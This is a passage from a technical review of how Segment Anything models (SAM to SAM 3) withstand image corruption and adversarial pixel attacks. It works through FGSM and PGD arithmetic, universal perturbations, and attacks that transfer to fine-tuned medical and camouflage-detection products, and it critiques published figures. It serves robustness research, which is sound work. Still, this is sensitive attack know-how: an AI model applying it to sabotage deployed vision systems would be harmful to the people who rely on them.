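On MSRA10K, one of the datasets used to train RobustSAM, SAM's IoU was 0.840 on clear test images and 0.819 on damaged ones. RobustSAM scored 0.873 and 0.861. It was about 4 percentage points better on damaged images, but also about 3 points better on clear ones. Damage lowered SAM's score by 2.1 points and RobustSAM's by 1.2. Most of RobustSAM's gain on this dataset therefore looks like a general improvement, perhaps because it had trained on similar pictures.

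The gap between scores on clear and damaged images can also be misleading on its own. When Chen and colleagues cleaned the images with a restoration program called AirNet before giving them to SAM, the gap was only 0.8 points because AirNet had made the clear images worse. On damaged images, this combination scored slightly below plain SAM.

### Systems built on SAM 3

Two 2026 studies tested how image corruption affects systems that use SAM 3 with its weights unchanged. Both give the system a list of class names and have it assign one to each pixel. This is harder than outlining something the user has clicked on, because a perfect outline with the wrong class name counts as an error.

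*ActiveSAM* (Tran and Shen, 2026) uses SAM 3's presence score to save time. It first processes a small version of the image and discards every class whose presence score is below 0.1, then draws detailed masks only for the remaining classes. Tran and Shen tested it on six benchmarks with four corruptions at the highest severity. They ran the same tests on SegEarth-OV3, which also uses SAM 3, and CorrCLIP, which is based on CLIP, an older model that matches images with text. The table shows mean IoU in per cent.

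| Condition | ActiveSAM | SegEarth-OV3 | CorrCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65.8 | 63.3 | 54.8 |
| Fog | 62.6 | 60.7 | 42.6 |
| JPEG compression | 58.2 | 56.3 | 43.6 |
| Motion blur | 54.5 | 52.9 | 35.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 48.5 | 44.9 | 16.0 |

The two systems based on SAM 3 held up much better than CorrCLIP, though noise still lowered ActiveSAM's score by about a quarter. The drop was larger on the street scenes of Cityscapes, from 73.0 to 47.7. Noise did more harm than motion blur here, whereas Huang and colleagues found the reverse for the original SAM. The new encoder could explain the difference, or noise might interfere more with naming objects than with outlining them, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

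The figures also don show how plain SAM 3 performs on degraded images, because Tran and Shen tested it only on clean ones. Their additions could therefore improve or worsen its results under these conditions. For example, if noise lowers the presence score for "bicycle" from 0.3 to 0.05, ActiveSAM discards every bicycle before drawing any masks. On clean images, the filter keeps 93.8 per cent of the classes actually present, averaged over eight benchmarks. Repeating the count on noisy images would show whether the filter causes some of the loss.

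In *ROSE-SAM3*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a corruption benchmark from eight datasets of aerial and satellite images. The six corruptions are Gaussian noise, motion blur, reduced resolution, fog, shadow and stripes. Their system adds alternative descriptions of each class to SAM 3's prompts, chosen by how the model responds to unlabelled images. It scored 57.3 per cent on clean images and an average of 54.7 per cent on corrupted ones. Noise was again the most harmful, lowering the score to 52.4 per cent.

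The 2.6-point loss isn't comparable with the larger losses in Tran and Shen's benchmark. Song and colleagues tested each corruption at only one strength. Their fog is a uniform layer of light grey, which may be a fair imitation of haze seen from above but not of fog on a road, where distant objects fade first.

ActiveSAM, a comparison model, scored 47.9 per cent on clean images and 50.0 per cent on corrupted ones, and it scored higher under each of the six corruptions than on clean images. Corruption is unlikely to help so consistently, so the clean and corrupted runs may have differed in some other way. Until someone explains this, differences of two or three points between the clean and corrupted scores are weak evidence of how corruption affects a model.

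The extra descriptions seem to help about as much on clean images as on corrupted ones. On the Vaihingen dataset of aerial photographs, they added 4.5 points on clean images and 5.2 on corrupted ones. On OpenEarthMap, the gains were 1.3 and 1.4 points. Like RobustSAM, the method raises the score in all conditions but does little to reduce the loss from corruption.

### Photographs of real weather

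Testing on real photographs avoids both crude filters and the shifting edges of redrawn scenes. Chen and colleagues tested RobustSAM on the BDD100K and LIS datasets, which together include real darkness, blur, rain and snow. They report that it generalised well to real images, although it was trained only on artificially degraded ones.

ACDC, a dataset that Song and colleagues mention, would suit a similar test of plain SAM 3. It contains driving scenes photographed in fog, rain and snow and at night, with matching views of the same places in normal conditions. A tester could enter the prompt "car" for both views and score each against its own annotations. The parked cars will have changed between visits, so the tester would have to compare average scores rather than scores for individual cars. Night scenes need particular care because the people drawing the reference masks may not be able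 to see the edges either.

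## Attacking one image and one prompt

Fog and sensor noise damage a picture at random, but an attacker with the model's weights can calculate which pixel changes will degrade the mask most. This is easiest when the attacker knows the photograph and the prompt in advance. Researchers started with that case in 2023, using the original SAM. The figures below all come from that model and are now outdated, but the method needs only public weights, so it should also run on SAM 3.

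### Following the gradient

To erase a mask, the attacker has to find changes to the photograph that push SAM's scores for the object below zero, the threshold for including a location in the mask. The first step is to define a loss, a single number for how far the output is from what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants every score z to be −10, a simple loss is

loss = sum of (z + 10)² over all locations

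The attacker then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each colour value, this is roughly how much the loss would rise if that value went up by one level and everything else stayed the same. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train a network, except that they keep the images fixed and adjust the weights.

Let g be the gradient for one colour value and d the change the attacker makes to it. For small changes,

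change in loss ≈ sum of g × d over all colour values

If no d may exceed the budget, this sum is lowest when every colour value moves by the full budget, down where g is positive and up where g is negative. Only the sign of g matters. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2015.

The sum also explains why changes too small to see can be enough. A picture at SAM's input size has 1024 × 1024 × 3, or about 3.1 million, colour values. If moving one value by one level in the right direction lowered a score by only 0.00001 (an invented figure), moving all of them would lower it by about 31.

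A made-up model with three grey pixels, a, b and c, and a single output score shows one step in full:

z = 0.5a − 0.04b − 0.01c − 43

With a = 100, b = 50 and c = 100, the score is 4, so the location is in the mask. The loss is (4 + 10)² = 196. Its slope with respect to z is 2 × 14 = 28, so the gradient for each pixel is 28 times that pixel's weight in the formula. The attacker takes a step of two levels:

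| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Gradient of the loss | 14 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| Step | −2 | +2 | +2 |
| New value | 98 | 52 | 102 |

The score falls from 4 to 2.9 and the loss from 196 to about 166. FGSM itself takes a single step as large as the budget allows. With a budget of eight levels, the pixels become 92, 58 and 108, the score drops to −0.4 and the location is no longer in the mask.

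Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues published in 2018, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each. If a step moves a colour value beyond the budget, PGD moves it back to the limit. In the example, four steps of two levels end up where FGSM's single step did. A fifth step would lower *a* to 90, ten levels from its original value, so PGD returns it to 92.

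Repeated steps have no advantage over a single large step in the example because the formula is linear, so the signs never change. SAM is far from linear, so brightening a pixel may help the attack at first but hinder it once neighbouring pixels have changed, when darkening it would help instead. A single large step can't adjust for this.

### The first attacks on SAM

Attack-SAM appeared in May 2023, less than a month after SAM. *A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) describes it as the first comprehensive study of SAM's susceptibility to such attacks. Older attacks mostly tried to change a label, for instance from "dog" to "cat". SAM's masks have no labels, so Zhang and colleagues made removing the mask their basic goal and used a loss much like the one above.

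They found that the simple version can use part of the budget on background that needs no change. If a location already has a score of −15, for example, its loss is (−15 + 10)² = 25, so the attack would try to raise the score back to −10. Their solution, ClipMSE, treats every score below −10 as exactly −10. Those locations then contribute nothing to the gradient, and the attack concentrates on what remains of the mask.

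With ClipMSE, ten steps of PGD reduced mIoU to 0.05, compared with 0.16 for the simple loss. The choice of loss can therefore make SAM look three times as robust as it is, even with the same budget and number of steps. The loss hardly mattered for FGSM, because one step seldom pushes a score below −10.

Huang and colleagues compared four attacks at a budget of 8/255, using the loss that SAM's developers had used for training. Pixel accuracy, averaged over the object and the background, was 0.976 on clean photographs from SA-1B. FGSM lowered it only to 0.897, while PGD and the similar BIM attack, with ten steps each, lowered it to about 0.68. SegPGD, which was designed for segmentation models, lowered it to 0.693, so the specialised method had no advantage here.

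One of the strongest attacks Huang and colleagues tested still left an object IoU of 0.23, well above Attack-SAM's 0.05. Part of the reason may be that they scored the best of SAM's three masks, so an attack had to spoil all three to lower the score.

Some attacks change the image visibly. *Robustness of SAM* (Zhang, Qiao and colleagues, 2023), by a team that shares several members with Attack-SAM's, tested a patch attack, which confines the changes to a small area but lets the colours inside it take any value. The attacker can compute the patch with the same gradient steps, applied only to the pixels inside it. The patches covered between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the image. On an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, that is a square with sides of roughly 72 to 229 pixels.

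The researchers trained one patch to work on many images, which is harder than designing a new one for each photograph. A patch can also ruin a mask just by covering part of the object. Testers therefore need to compare its score with that of a plain grey square in the same place to tell how much of the damage came from the trained pattern.

### One hundred photographs of one person

Jankowski and colleagues tested a task that an ordinary user might set, outlining the person in a photograph given only a word. They hand-picked 100 photographs of single people from SAM's training data, which they expected to give the model a slight advantage. They kept the box from the separate detector, GroundingDINO, fixed while they altered the picture, so that an attack could not succeed by misleading the detector.

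The researchers modified FGSM to invert the mask, so that SAM would select everything except the person. Their version computes the squared difference between SAM's probability at each location and the value in a target mask, then moves every colour value by one level against the gradient. Because it repeats this many times, it is closer to PGD than to FGSM, though it has no fixed budget. The target mask can be any shape. In a smaller trial, the researchers produced masks that spelled out text, which took many more steps.

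The researchers report only the IoU with the original mask, which is zero for both an empty mask and a perfectly inverted one. Their low scores therefore don't show that the inversion worked, but even if it didn't, a destroyed mask is useless to someone who wanted to segment the person.

Their second white-box attack, which they invented, is the Focused Iterative Gradient Attack (FIGA). It builds on the older Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which ranks pixels by their influence on the output and changes only one at a time. JSMA's changes are hard to notice, but the method is very slow on a large photograph. FIGA calculates the gradient for the whole image, keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. It then moves the selected pixels by a fixed step against the gradient and repeats the process, possibly selecting different pixels. FIGA is the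 same as JSMA when k = 1 and the same as FGSM when k equals the number of pixels.

In the three-pixel example, FIGA with k = 1 and a step of five levels would change only a, the most influential pixel. Two steps lower a from 100 to 90 and the score from 4 to −1, whereas FGSM lowered the score to −0.4. Because FIGA concentrates on the most influential pixel, its mean squared change is smaller than FGSM's (10²/3, or about 33, against 64), but its largest change is bigger (10 levels against eight).

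The researchers used an automatic tuning program to choose k = 2,653, about 0.25 per cent of the pixels in a 1024 by 1024 image, and a step of five levels. The table gives the IoU between the masks before and after each attack, in per cent with the standard deviation. The last two columns give the size of the change for the word "person".

| Attack | "person" | "human" | "man" | Mean squared change | Largest change |
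|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified FGSM | 1.4 ± 5.2 | 5.7 ± 19.6 | 3.3 ± 12.3 | 13 | 12 |
| FIGA | 1.7 ± 2.2 | 19.0 ± 23.4 | 19.0 ± 24.3 | 7 | 254 |
| SIMBA | 67.0 ± 23.0 | 67.5 ± 23.8 | 68.1 ± 22.9 | 2,927 | 226 |
| EBAD | 96.0 ± 4.0 | 94.0 ± 4.0 | 93.0 ± 3.0 | 29,549 | 248 |

Both white-box attacks almost completely destroyed the masks for "person". FIGA made the smaller change by one measure and the larger by the other. Jankowski and colleagues consider both changes invisible, but the example pictures they offer as proof come from the modified FGSM. The claim is doubtful for FIGA's pictures because of the size of its largest pixel change, particularly if several pixels changed that much lie close together.

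The researchers also report that FIGA runs faster than JSMA, which is very likely because FIGA changes thousands of pixels at a time. However, they give no running times, and their results table doesn't include JSMA.

### A different word and a little noise

Jankowski and colleagues computed the two white-box attacks only for "person" and reused the altered pictures for "human" and "man". For SAM, the new word could change only the box. Each photograph showed one person, so the boxes were probably very similar.

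FIGA still lost some of its effect. The standard deviation was above 23, so some masks must have recovered a good deal while others stayed broken. The modified FGSM held up better, perhaps because it spreads its changes over the whole picture and depends less on any one group of pixels. Reporting how far each box had moved would have made the comparison more informative. A large recovery would mean that the attack was fragile if the box had shifted by three pixels, but it would mean much less if the detector had found only the person's head.

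FIGA was also the only one of the two attacks that quickly lost its effect when the researchers added random noise to the attacked pictures. They had expected this of both attacks because they thought each had found a narrow set of pixel values, and that SAM would behave normally outside it.

By contrast, the average modified FGSM attack still worked after the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 3.6 levels, which matched the attack's own typical change per colour value (the square root of 13). Only much heavier noise restored a proper mask.

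The sum of g × d explains how an attack can survive noise as strong as itself. Each of the 3.1 million colour values from earlier can change a score by 0.00001 per level. If the attacker moves every value one level in the chosen direction, the effects add up to 31. Noise of the same strength moves each value one level up or down at random, so most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is 0.00001 times the square root of 3.1 million, or about 0.02.

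FIGA's failure is harder to explain. Noise of a few levels hardly affects a pixel that the attack has changed by 250 levels, so the largest changes survived. FIGA may also rely on many smaller changes, or it may stop when the scores are only just below zero, where slight noise can bring the mask back. Comparing the attacked images' scores before and after the noise would help to decide between these explanations.

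### Two black-box attacks that failed

Jankowski and colleagues also tried two black-box attacks, which don't need SAM's weights. They concluded that both failed, and took this as a sign of how difficult such attacks are on complex models. Both attacks did fail, but the supporting figures raise doubts about what the attacks did to the pictures.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduces SIMBA. SIMBA picks a random direction, such as one colour of one pixel or a faint wave pattern across the picture, and adds a small amount of it. It keeps the change if the model becomes less confident, and otherwise tries subtracting the same amount. It never uses a direction twice, and it needs about 1.4 to 1.5 queries for each update.

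Guo and colleagues needed a median of 944 queries to attack an image classifier, where they only had to make some wrong label more likely than the right one. An attacker who wants to remove a person from SAM's output has to change the decision at many thousands of locations, so it isn't surprising that the same search does worse against SAM.

The directions in SIMBA are at right angles to each other, so their squares add up, and T updates with a step of size ε can produce a total squared change of at most T × ε². Guo and colleagues allowed 10,000 updates with a step of 0.2. If that is on a scale from 0 to 1, it corresponds to 51 levels. Spread over the 3.1 million colour values of a 1024 by 1024 picture, the mean squared change could be no more than

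10,000 × 51² / 3,145,728 ≈ 8

Jankowski and colleagues report 2,927. With the original step size, SIMBA would need about 3.5 million updates to reach that figure, and each update would take at least one run of SAM's large encoder. They must have used a much larger step, or the figure is wrong. They report neither the step size nor the number of queries, so readers can't tell how extensive the search was. They also include no control with random noise of the same size, and a typical change of 54 levels might lower the IoU to 67 per cent without any search.

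*Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2023) introduces EBAD, an attack that relies mainly on substitute models. EBAD runs PGD against a weighted sum of the substitutes' losses, tests the resulting image on the target, and adjusts the weights according to how well the image worked. It uses at most 20 queries for segmentation. In the paper's own tests, it reduced the mIoU of other segmentation models to between 0.9 and 1.55 per cent.

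However, those targets were similar to the substitutes. All the substitutes used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as their backbone, and the targets used either the same network or its larger version, ResNet-101. SAM is far larger, but it also has a transformer encoder and responds to a box instead of labelling every pixel. The experiment by Jankowski and colleagues can't separate the effect of size from the effects of these other differences. It does show that this set of substitutes was useless against SAM, though Shen and colleagues report that their region-level attack succeeded in a black-box setting.

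EBAD's reported changes are also very hard to believe. A mean squared change of 29,549 implies a typical shift of 172 levels out of 255, and a mid-grey value of 128 can't move that far in either direction. Most of the picture would have to be close to unrecognisable, yet SAM's mask supposedly matched the original with an IoU of 96 per cent. In their own segmentation tests, Cai and colleagues limited the change to eight levels, which keeps the mean squared change to at most 64.

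One possible explanation is a common programming mistake. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and a program that subtracts two of them in that format can't represent a negative result. A fall of eight levels comes out as 256 − 8, or 248. If half the values in a picture rose by eight and the other half fell by eight, the program would report a largest change of 248 and a mean squared change of

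(8² + 248²) / 2 = 30,784

The reported averages for "person" are 247.6 and 29,549. This may be a coincidence, and the figures for the other two words fit less well, but the researchers published their code, so somebody could check. If the code contains the mistake, EBAD made a tiny change that had no effect, so its result is not evidence that SAM can withstand a huge one.

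## Attacks that carry over to other prompts, images and models

Attackers can usually download SAM's weights, but they don't know where a user will click, which photograph someone will upload, or how a company has retrained the model. An attack transfers if it still works on a prompt, image or model other than those it was computed for. Nearly all the measurements below predate 2025 and concern the first SAM, so they are historical, but SAM 3 has everything the methods require.

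### Why an attack on one click misses the next

The gradient in a one-click attack measures how each pixel affects the scores for that click. A different click makes the decoder use the embedding differently, so the attack may barely change that click's scores. In an invented example, the embedding has only two numbers, u = 6 and v = 5. The score for click A is u − 2 and the score for click B is v − 2. An attacker who targets click A lowers u to 0, which takes A's score from 4 to −2 and erases its mask but leaves B's score at 3.

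The obvious remedy is to attack many clicks at once. Zhang and colleagues tried this in Attack-SAM, and Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023) measured how well it works in *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*. Their attack aims to make SAM return the mask it would produce for a different photograph, so a higher mIoU in these tests means a stronger attack. They computed the attack for between 1 and 100 clicks and tested it on 64 others, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

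Training on more clicks made the attack work better on unseen clicks but worse on the training clicks, because the same small budget had to cover all of them. With 100 training clicks, the mIoU with the intended mask was 58 per cent on those clicks and 47 per cent on new ones.

Zheng and colleagues then dropped the decoder from the calculation and changed the photograph until its embedding resembled that of the target photograph. The mIoU rose to 76 per cent, well above what the other method achieved even on the clicks it had trained on. If two photographs have nearly the same embedding, SAM produces nearly the same mask for both, given any one prompt.

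### Corrupting the embedding

Croce and Hein have a simpler goal, which is to move the embedding as far as possible from where it was. If x is the photograph, d the change to it and E the image encoder, their attack looks for the d that maximises

‖E(x + d) − E(x)‖²

while no colour value changes by more than the budget. The expression subtracts the two embeddings, squares each of the roughly one million differences and adds them up. The prompt doesn't appear in it. In the invented example, lowering u by 6 gives a squared distance of 36, and lowering v by 6 as well gives 72, so this attacker has a reason to disturb both clicks.

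The objective doesn't specify a direction. Raising u and v by 6 would also give 72, but both scores would go up. This fits the varied failures that Croce and Hein show for box prompts, where some masks almost vanish, some cover the part of the box outside the object, and some spill over its edge.

The attacks used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The table gives SAM's percentage mIoU against the ADE20K annotations for one click placed as far inside each object as possible.

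| Attack | None | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed for each photograph | 59.9 | 16.7 | 11.6 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Universal | 59.9 | 59.0 | 45.1 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Adding clicks generally didn't fix the mask. Croce and Hein tried up to four clicks inside the object and four outside it, but they show these results only in example pictures, with no average score.

Users can partly defend against the perturbation with an option in SAM's code that cuts the image into overlapping crops, segments each one separately and merges the results. Each crop gets its own embedding and contains only a piece of the perturbation, and in some cases SAM could again outline several objects, especially small ones. Croce and Hein then designed an attack that works on a random crop in 80 per cent of its steps. It damaged the crop-based masks more than the original attack did, and the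 ordinary masks slightly less. A tester who reports that cropping helps should therefore also try an attack designed for it.

### Hiding one region

An attack on the whole embedding tends to spoil every mask in the picture, which a user would soon notice. The region-level attack by Shen and colleagues tries to hide a single object and leave the rest alone. It minimises the average of the Attack-SAM loss over its grid of points:

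loss = (1/n) × sum of the loss for each of the n points

In the tests, the rectangle was a third of the image's width and height, and the test click fell at random inside it. A click could therefore land on the grass beside the dog, and the score includes such clicks.

The grid works because neighbouring clicks produce similar scores, so an attack that defeats two points usually defeats the ones in between. Wider spacing weakens the attack only moderately. The version Shen and colleagues designed for transfer between models reduced mIoU to 9.0 per cent with points 50 pixels apart and to 12.7 per cent with points 80 pixels apart.

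### One perturbation for every photograph

Training a universal perturbation resembles training a model. The attacker adds the same pattern to a batch of photographs and computes which changes to the pattern would do the most damage across the batch. The attacker then makes a small change, cuts anything over the budget back to the limit, and repeats the process with another batch. Croce and Hein used 100 training photographs in batches of ten, and rescaled each photograph's gradient so that none dominated. They tested the pattern on photographs outside the training set.

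Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, found that the method could fail badly when they adapted Attack-SAM by changing the training photograph at every step. With a budget of 10/255, the masks of unseen photographs before and after the attack still had an mIoU of 59.5 per cent. Random noise of up to the same size left it at 87 per cent, so the training had some effect, but most masks probably remained recognisable. When they kept attacking a single photograph, the mIoU for that photograph fell to zero.

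Their solution was to train the pattern as if it were a picture in its own right. They feed it to SAM's encoder alone and then added to a random photograph, and adjust it so that the two embeddings are similar. The embedding of the pattern should also differ from those of 100 ordinary photographs. The loss is

loss = −log [ exp(s/t) / (exp(s/t) + sum of exp(rᵢ/t)) ]

where s is the similarity between the pattern alone and the pattern on a photograph, rᵢ is its similarity to ordinary photograph i, and t is a constant, 0.1 by default. After training, Han and colleagues measured average similarities of 0.87 for s and 0.34 for r. If all 100 photographs had exactly that value, the fraction would be 6,003/(6,003 + 100 × 30), or 0.67, and the loss about 0.41. A pattern that SAM mostly ignored would have a low s, because the photograph underneath would determine the embedding.

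This pattern reduced the mIoU to 15 per cent. The similarities between SAM's encodings of the photographs help to explain why. An attacked photograph had a similarity of 0.40 to its original, whereas two unrelated photographs averaged 0.55.

Han and colleagues attribute the first method's failure to its changing target, since each new photograph has a different correct mask. Croce and Hein's results make this doubtful as a general explanation. They also changed the photographs and measured damage on each one separately, yet their universal perturbation left 11 per cent at 8/255. Unlike the first method, theirs attacked the embedding and averaged over ten photographs per step. Either difference could explain why it worked, and testing them separately would show which does.

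### DarkSAM

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, kept the decoder in the calculation and still produced a working universal perturbation. For each training photograph, they gave SAM ten random prompts and merged the resulting masks into one rough map of the objects. The "spatial part" of the attack then tries to invert this map by pushing scores inside the objects towards −1 and scores elsewhere towards +1.

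The frequency part works on the picture itself. A wavelet transform separates an image into coarse structure, such as outlines and broad areas of colour, and fine detail, such as texture. The attack tries to keep the coarse structure as it was and change the detail. The complete loss is

loss = spatial error + 0.1 × (coarse change − 0.01 × fine change)

Zhou and colleagues added the second part because of the disputed finding that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

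They trained each perturbation on 100 photographs and tested it on 2,000, using the smallest of the three SAM models and a perturbation budget of 10/255. The table shows the mIoU (%) between the model's masks and the annotations, for perturbations trained on SA-1B photographs with the same type of prompt as in the test.

| Prompt | ADE20K | MS-COCO | Cityscapes | SA-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click, no attack | 65.4 | 62.8 | 50.7 | 77.2 |
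| Click, attacked | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Box, no attack | 74.6 | 79.0 | 64.6 | 89.4 |
| Box, attacked | 16.8 | 27.4 | 9.2 | 5.2 |

The training photographs made some difference. A perturbation trained only on Cityscapes street scenes left 22 per cent on MS-COCO with a click prompt, presumably because those scenes contain few kinds of object.

Zhou and colleagues call the attack "truly prompt-free", a stronger claim than their results support. When they trained it on clicks and tested it with boxes, using MS-COCO for both, mIoU fell by only 25 points, from 79 to about 54 per cent. Training with five clicks and five boxes largely solved the problem, lowering mIoU to about 7 per cent. A tester who wants the worst case should mix prompt types in the same way. The paper's "attack success rate" is the drop in mIoU in percentage points, not the share of attacks that succeeded.

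Zhou and colleagues compared DarkSAM with three existing universal attacks and two single-image attacks, SegPGD and Attack-SAM, which they adapted to work on many images. Attack-SAM, the only one of the five designed for SAM, lowered mIoU with click prompts on ADE20K by 3 points, while DarkSAM lowered it by 65. The comparison omits the two universal attacks on SAM's encoder, by Croce and Hein and by Han and colleagues, which would have been much stronger baselines.

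It is also unclear how the frequency part could matter. The published algorithm keeps colour values between 0 and 1, so the squared change can't exceed (10/255)², or about 0.0015, and the fine-detail term can alter the loss by at most about 0.0000015. By comparison, a single background score of −10 that should be +1 has a squared error of 121. Yet Zhou and colleagues report that removing any component weakens the attack. If the code measures this term on a scale of 0 to 255, the term would be about 65,000 times larger, which could explain their result.

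### From one SAM to another

Meta released the original SAM in three sizes, with 91, 308 and 636 million parameters. An attacker may have one of them while a website runs another. Shen and colleagues computed their region attack on the smallest model and tried it on the largest. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, the attack reduced mIoU to 41 per cent on the largest model, compared with less than 2 per cent on the smallest.

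An attack that fits one model too closely can rely on quirks that other models don't share. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues made several altered copies of the picture at each step. For each copy, they added a little noise, broke the picture down into coarse and fine patterns, and randomly strengthened or weakened each pattern by up to 10 per cent. The attack then followed the average of the steps calculated from the copies. With this change, the mIoU on the largest model dropped to 9 per cent. At 2/255 the copies hardly helped (45 per cent, compared with 46).

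They also tried the improved attack on models that other developers had derived from SAM or built to do the same job. Each score is a percentage that compares an attacked mask with a clean one.

| Target model | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, largest | 45.0 | 9.3 |
| HQ-SAM, smallest | 51.6 | 2.6 |
| HQ-SAM, largest | 71.0 | 29.5 |
| FastSAM, larger | 67.5 | 55.4 |
| MobileSAM | 72.9 | 57.0 |
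| EfficientSAM, larger | 11.8 | 11.6 |

HQ-SAM keeps SAM's encoder and adds parts that sharpen outlines. Its smallest version was the easiest target at 8/255. MobileSAM was the most resistant. Its developers trained a small new encoder to imitate the embeddings of SAM's large one, so the two encoders produce similar embeddings for ordinary photographs but are apparently vulnerable to different pixel changes.

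The EfficientSAM row is odd because a budget four times as large made almost no difference to the score. Either the smallest attack had already lowered the score as far as possible, or the score would have been low without any attack. Repeating the test on unaltered photographs would show which explanation is right.

Shen and colleagues also uploaded a few hand-picked pictures to Meta's public SAM demo. Some attacks worked, but others failed at some points in the region. The researchers suspect that the website processes uploaded images or has countermeasures. The test is too small to give a success rate, but it suggests that laboratory figures overstate how well the attacks work on a live service.

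Making another model draw a chosen mask is harder than spoiling the masks it draws. Zheng and colleagues' attack on the embedding scored 76 per cent on the smallest SAM but 26 per cent on the middle one and 23 per cent on the largest. They suspected the planted features were too weak. To check, they added the attacked picture to an unrelated photograph and measured which of the two the blend's embedding resembled more. The longer the attack ran, the less the attacked picture dominated the blend's embedding.

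They then rewarded the attack for dominating random patches cut from the same photograph, which raised the scores modestly, to 31 and 27 per cent. The paper lacks a control for chance, even though clicks at the same place in two unrelated photographs can produce overlapping masks.

### Products built on SAM

To attack fine-tuned systems, Xia and colleagues used only the public SAM and the picture they wanted to alter. Their analysis treats the encoder as a chain of stages. The effect of a pixel on the embedding is, roughly, the product of the slopes at each stage, and fine-tuning adds a small amount to every slope:

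original: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

fine-tuned: (f₁ + h₁) × (f₂ + h₂) × … × (fₘ + hₘ)

An attack built on a public model transfers to a fine-tuned version if the product of the stages' slopes keeps its sign for enough pixels. For example, two stages with slopes of 2 and 3 have a product of 6. If fine-tuning changes the slopes to 1.5 and 3.5, the product is 5.25, which is still positive, so an attacker using the public model still moves the pixel the right way. If the first slope had been 0.2, the same change would make it −0.3, and the product would go from 0.6 to −1.05. The attacker would then move that pixel the wrong way.

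Xia and colleagues don't know the h values, so they simulate them. Their loss measures how far the attack has moved the final embedding, then adds the changes at earlier stages, using random weights that differ at every step. This favors pixel changes that work across many sets of slopes, which are more likely to survive fine-tuning.

Each attack starts from a universal perturbation, prepared in advance using 20,000 ordinary photographs, and then runs for ten steps with a budget of 10/255. On a consumer graphics card, it took 0.36 seconds per picture, compared with 0.32 for the standard attack.

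| System and test images | Measure | No attack | Standard attack | Xia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs, CT scans | Dice, % | 81.9 | 40.8 | 5.2 |
| Shadows, ISTD | error rate, % | 1.4 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| Camouflage, COD10K | structural similarity | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Camouflage, CAMO | structural similarity | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Camouflage, CHAMELEON | structural similarity | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

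The damage was uneven. The shadow detector made about nine times as many errors but still got most of each picture right. When Xia and colleagues combined their method with another published attack, the detector's error rate reached 34 per cent.

The random weights account for nearly all the improvement on CT scans. Adding them to the standard attack reduced the Dice score from 41 to 6 per cent, while adding only the prepared perturbation reduced it to 38 per cent. Someone copying the attack could skip the demanding preparation with little loss on this task. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (2025) lists heavy dependence on source datasets as a weakness of existing transfer methods.

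Fine-tuning leaves the weakness in place partly because all three systems kept SAM's original encoder weights. The CT system used LoRA and the other two used adapters, both of which train small additions to the encoder. Developers choose LoRA and adapters to preserve what SAM has learned, but these techniques also preserve its sensitivity to certain pixel changes. Training on ordinary scans doesn't penalize that sensitivity. A new decoder doesn't help much either, because it was trained on undamaged embeddings and the attack gives it a damaged one.

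The experiments don't cover retraining every weight in the encoder. That would probably change more of the slopes, but it costs more, and a company could only find out whether it protects the product by attacking the product.

### What the failed attacks lacked

Of the two black-box attacks that failed against SAM, SIMBA used no model weights and EBAD relied on older, very different segmentation networks. Xia and colleagues and Shen and colleagues also attacked models without using their weights, but they started from a closely related model. This difference in access probably explains most of the difference in results. "Black-box" covers both situations, so readers need to check which weights the attacker had.

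Croce and Hein's work supports this explanation. They applied the universal perturbation they had trained on SAM to SEEM, another promptable model with a different encoder. SEEM's output stayed mostly stable, with mild damage. When they used SEEM's own weights, changes of 1/255 were enough to spoil its masks, including those it drew from text prompts. SEEM was therefore as vulnerable as SAM to an attacker who had its weights.

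MobileSAM's results suggest that the resemblance has to lie in the encoder's weights or structure, and even closely related models aren't interchangeable for computing attacks. Xia and colleagues' method did better than the standard attack when they computed it on the smallest or the largest SAM, but slightly worse when they computed it on the middle one. In that case, the largest model scored 29 per cent under their method and 25 per cent under the standard attack.

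Newer methods may narrow the gap. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor transfer between segmentation models to differences in how they use context from across the image. Its attack keeps only local information from the original image when computing the perturbation. The paper reports much better transfer across four models and three types of encoder, without extra computation. The tests used PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes, two standard datasets for labelling every pixel, so the method's value against promptable models needs separate evidence.

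SAM 3 has a different encoder from the first SAM, so perturbations made for the first SAM may well fail on it, as they did on SEEM. That would give little protection to a company that fine-tunes SAM 3, because an attacker can download SAM 3's weights and compute new perturbations. A useful test would use Xia and colleagues' attack to compute perturbations on the public SAM 3, then apply them to several fine-tuned versions, some with adapters and some with every weight retrained. It would include random noise of the same size as a control.

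## Attacks on video and on text prompts

The universal perturbation DarkSAM does much less damage to SAM 2 than to the original SAM. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it on two video datasets with a perturbation budget of 10/255. It cut the original SAM's mIoU by 98 per cent but SAM 2's by only 22 per cent. The researchers, several of whom had worked on DarkSAM, attributed much of the difference to SAM 2's memory of earlier frames and built a new attack, UAP-SAM2, to exploit that memory.

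SAM 3 keeps that memory and adds text prompts, which attackers can also target. Two teams published attacks on the model in August and September 2026.

### How memory protects a mask

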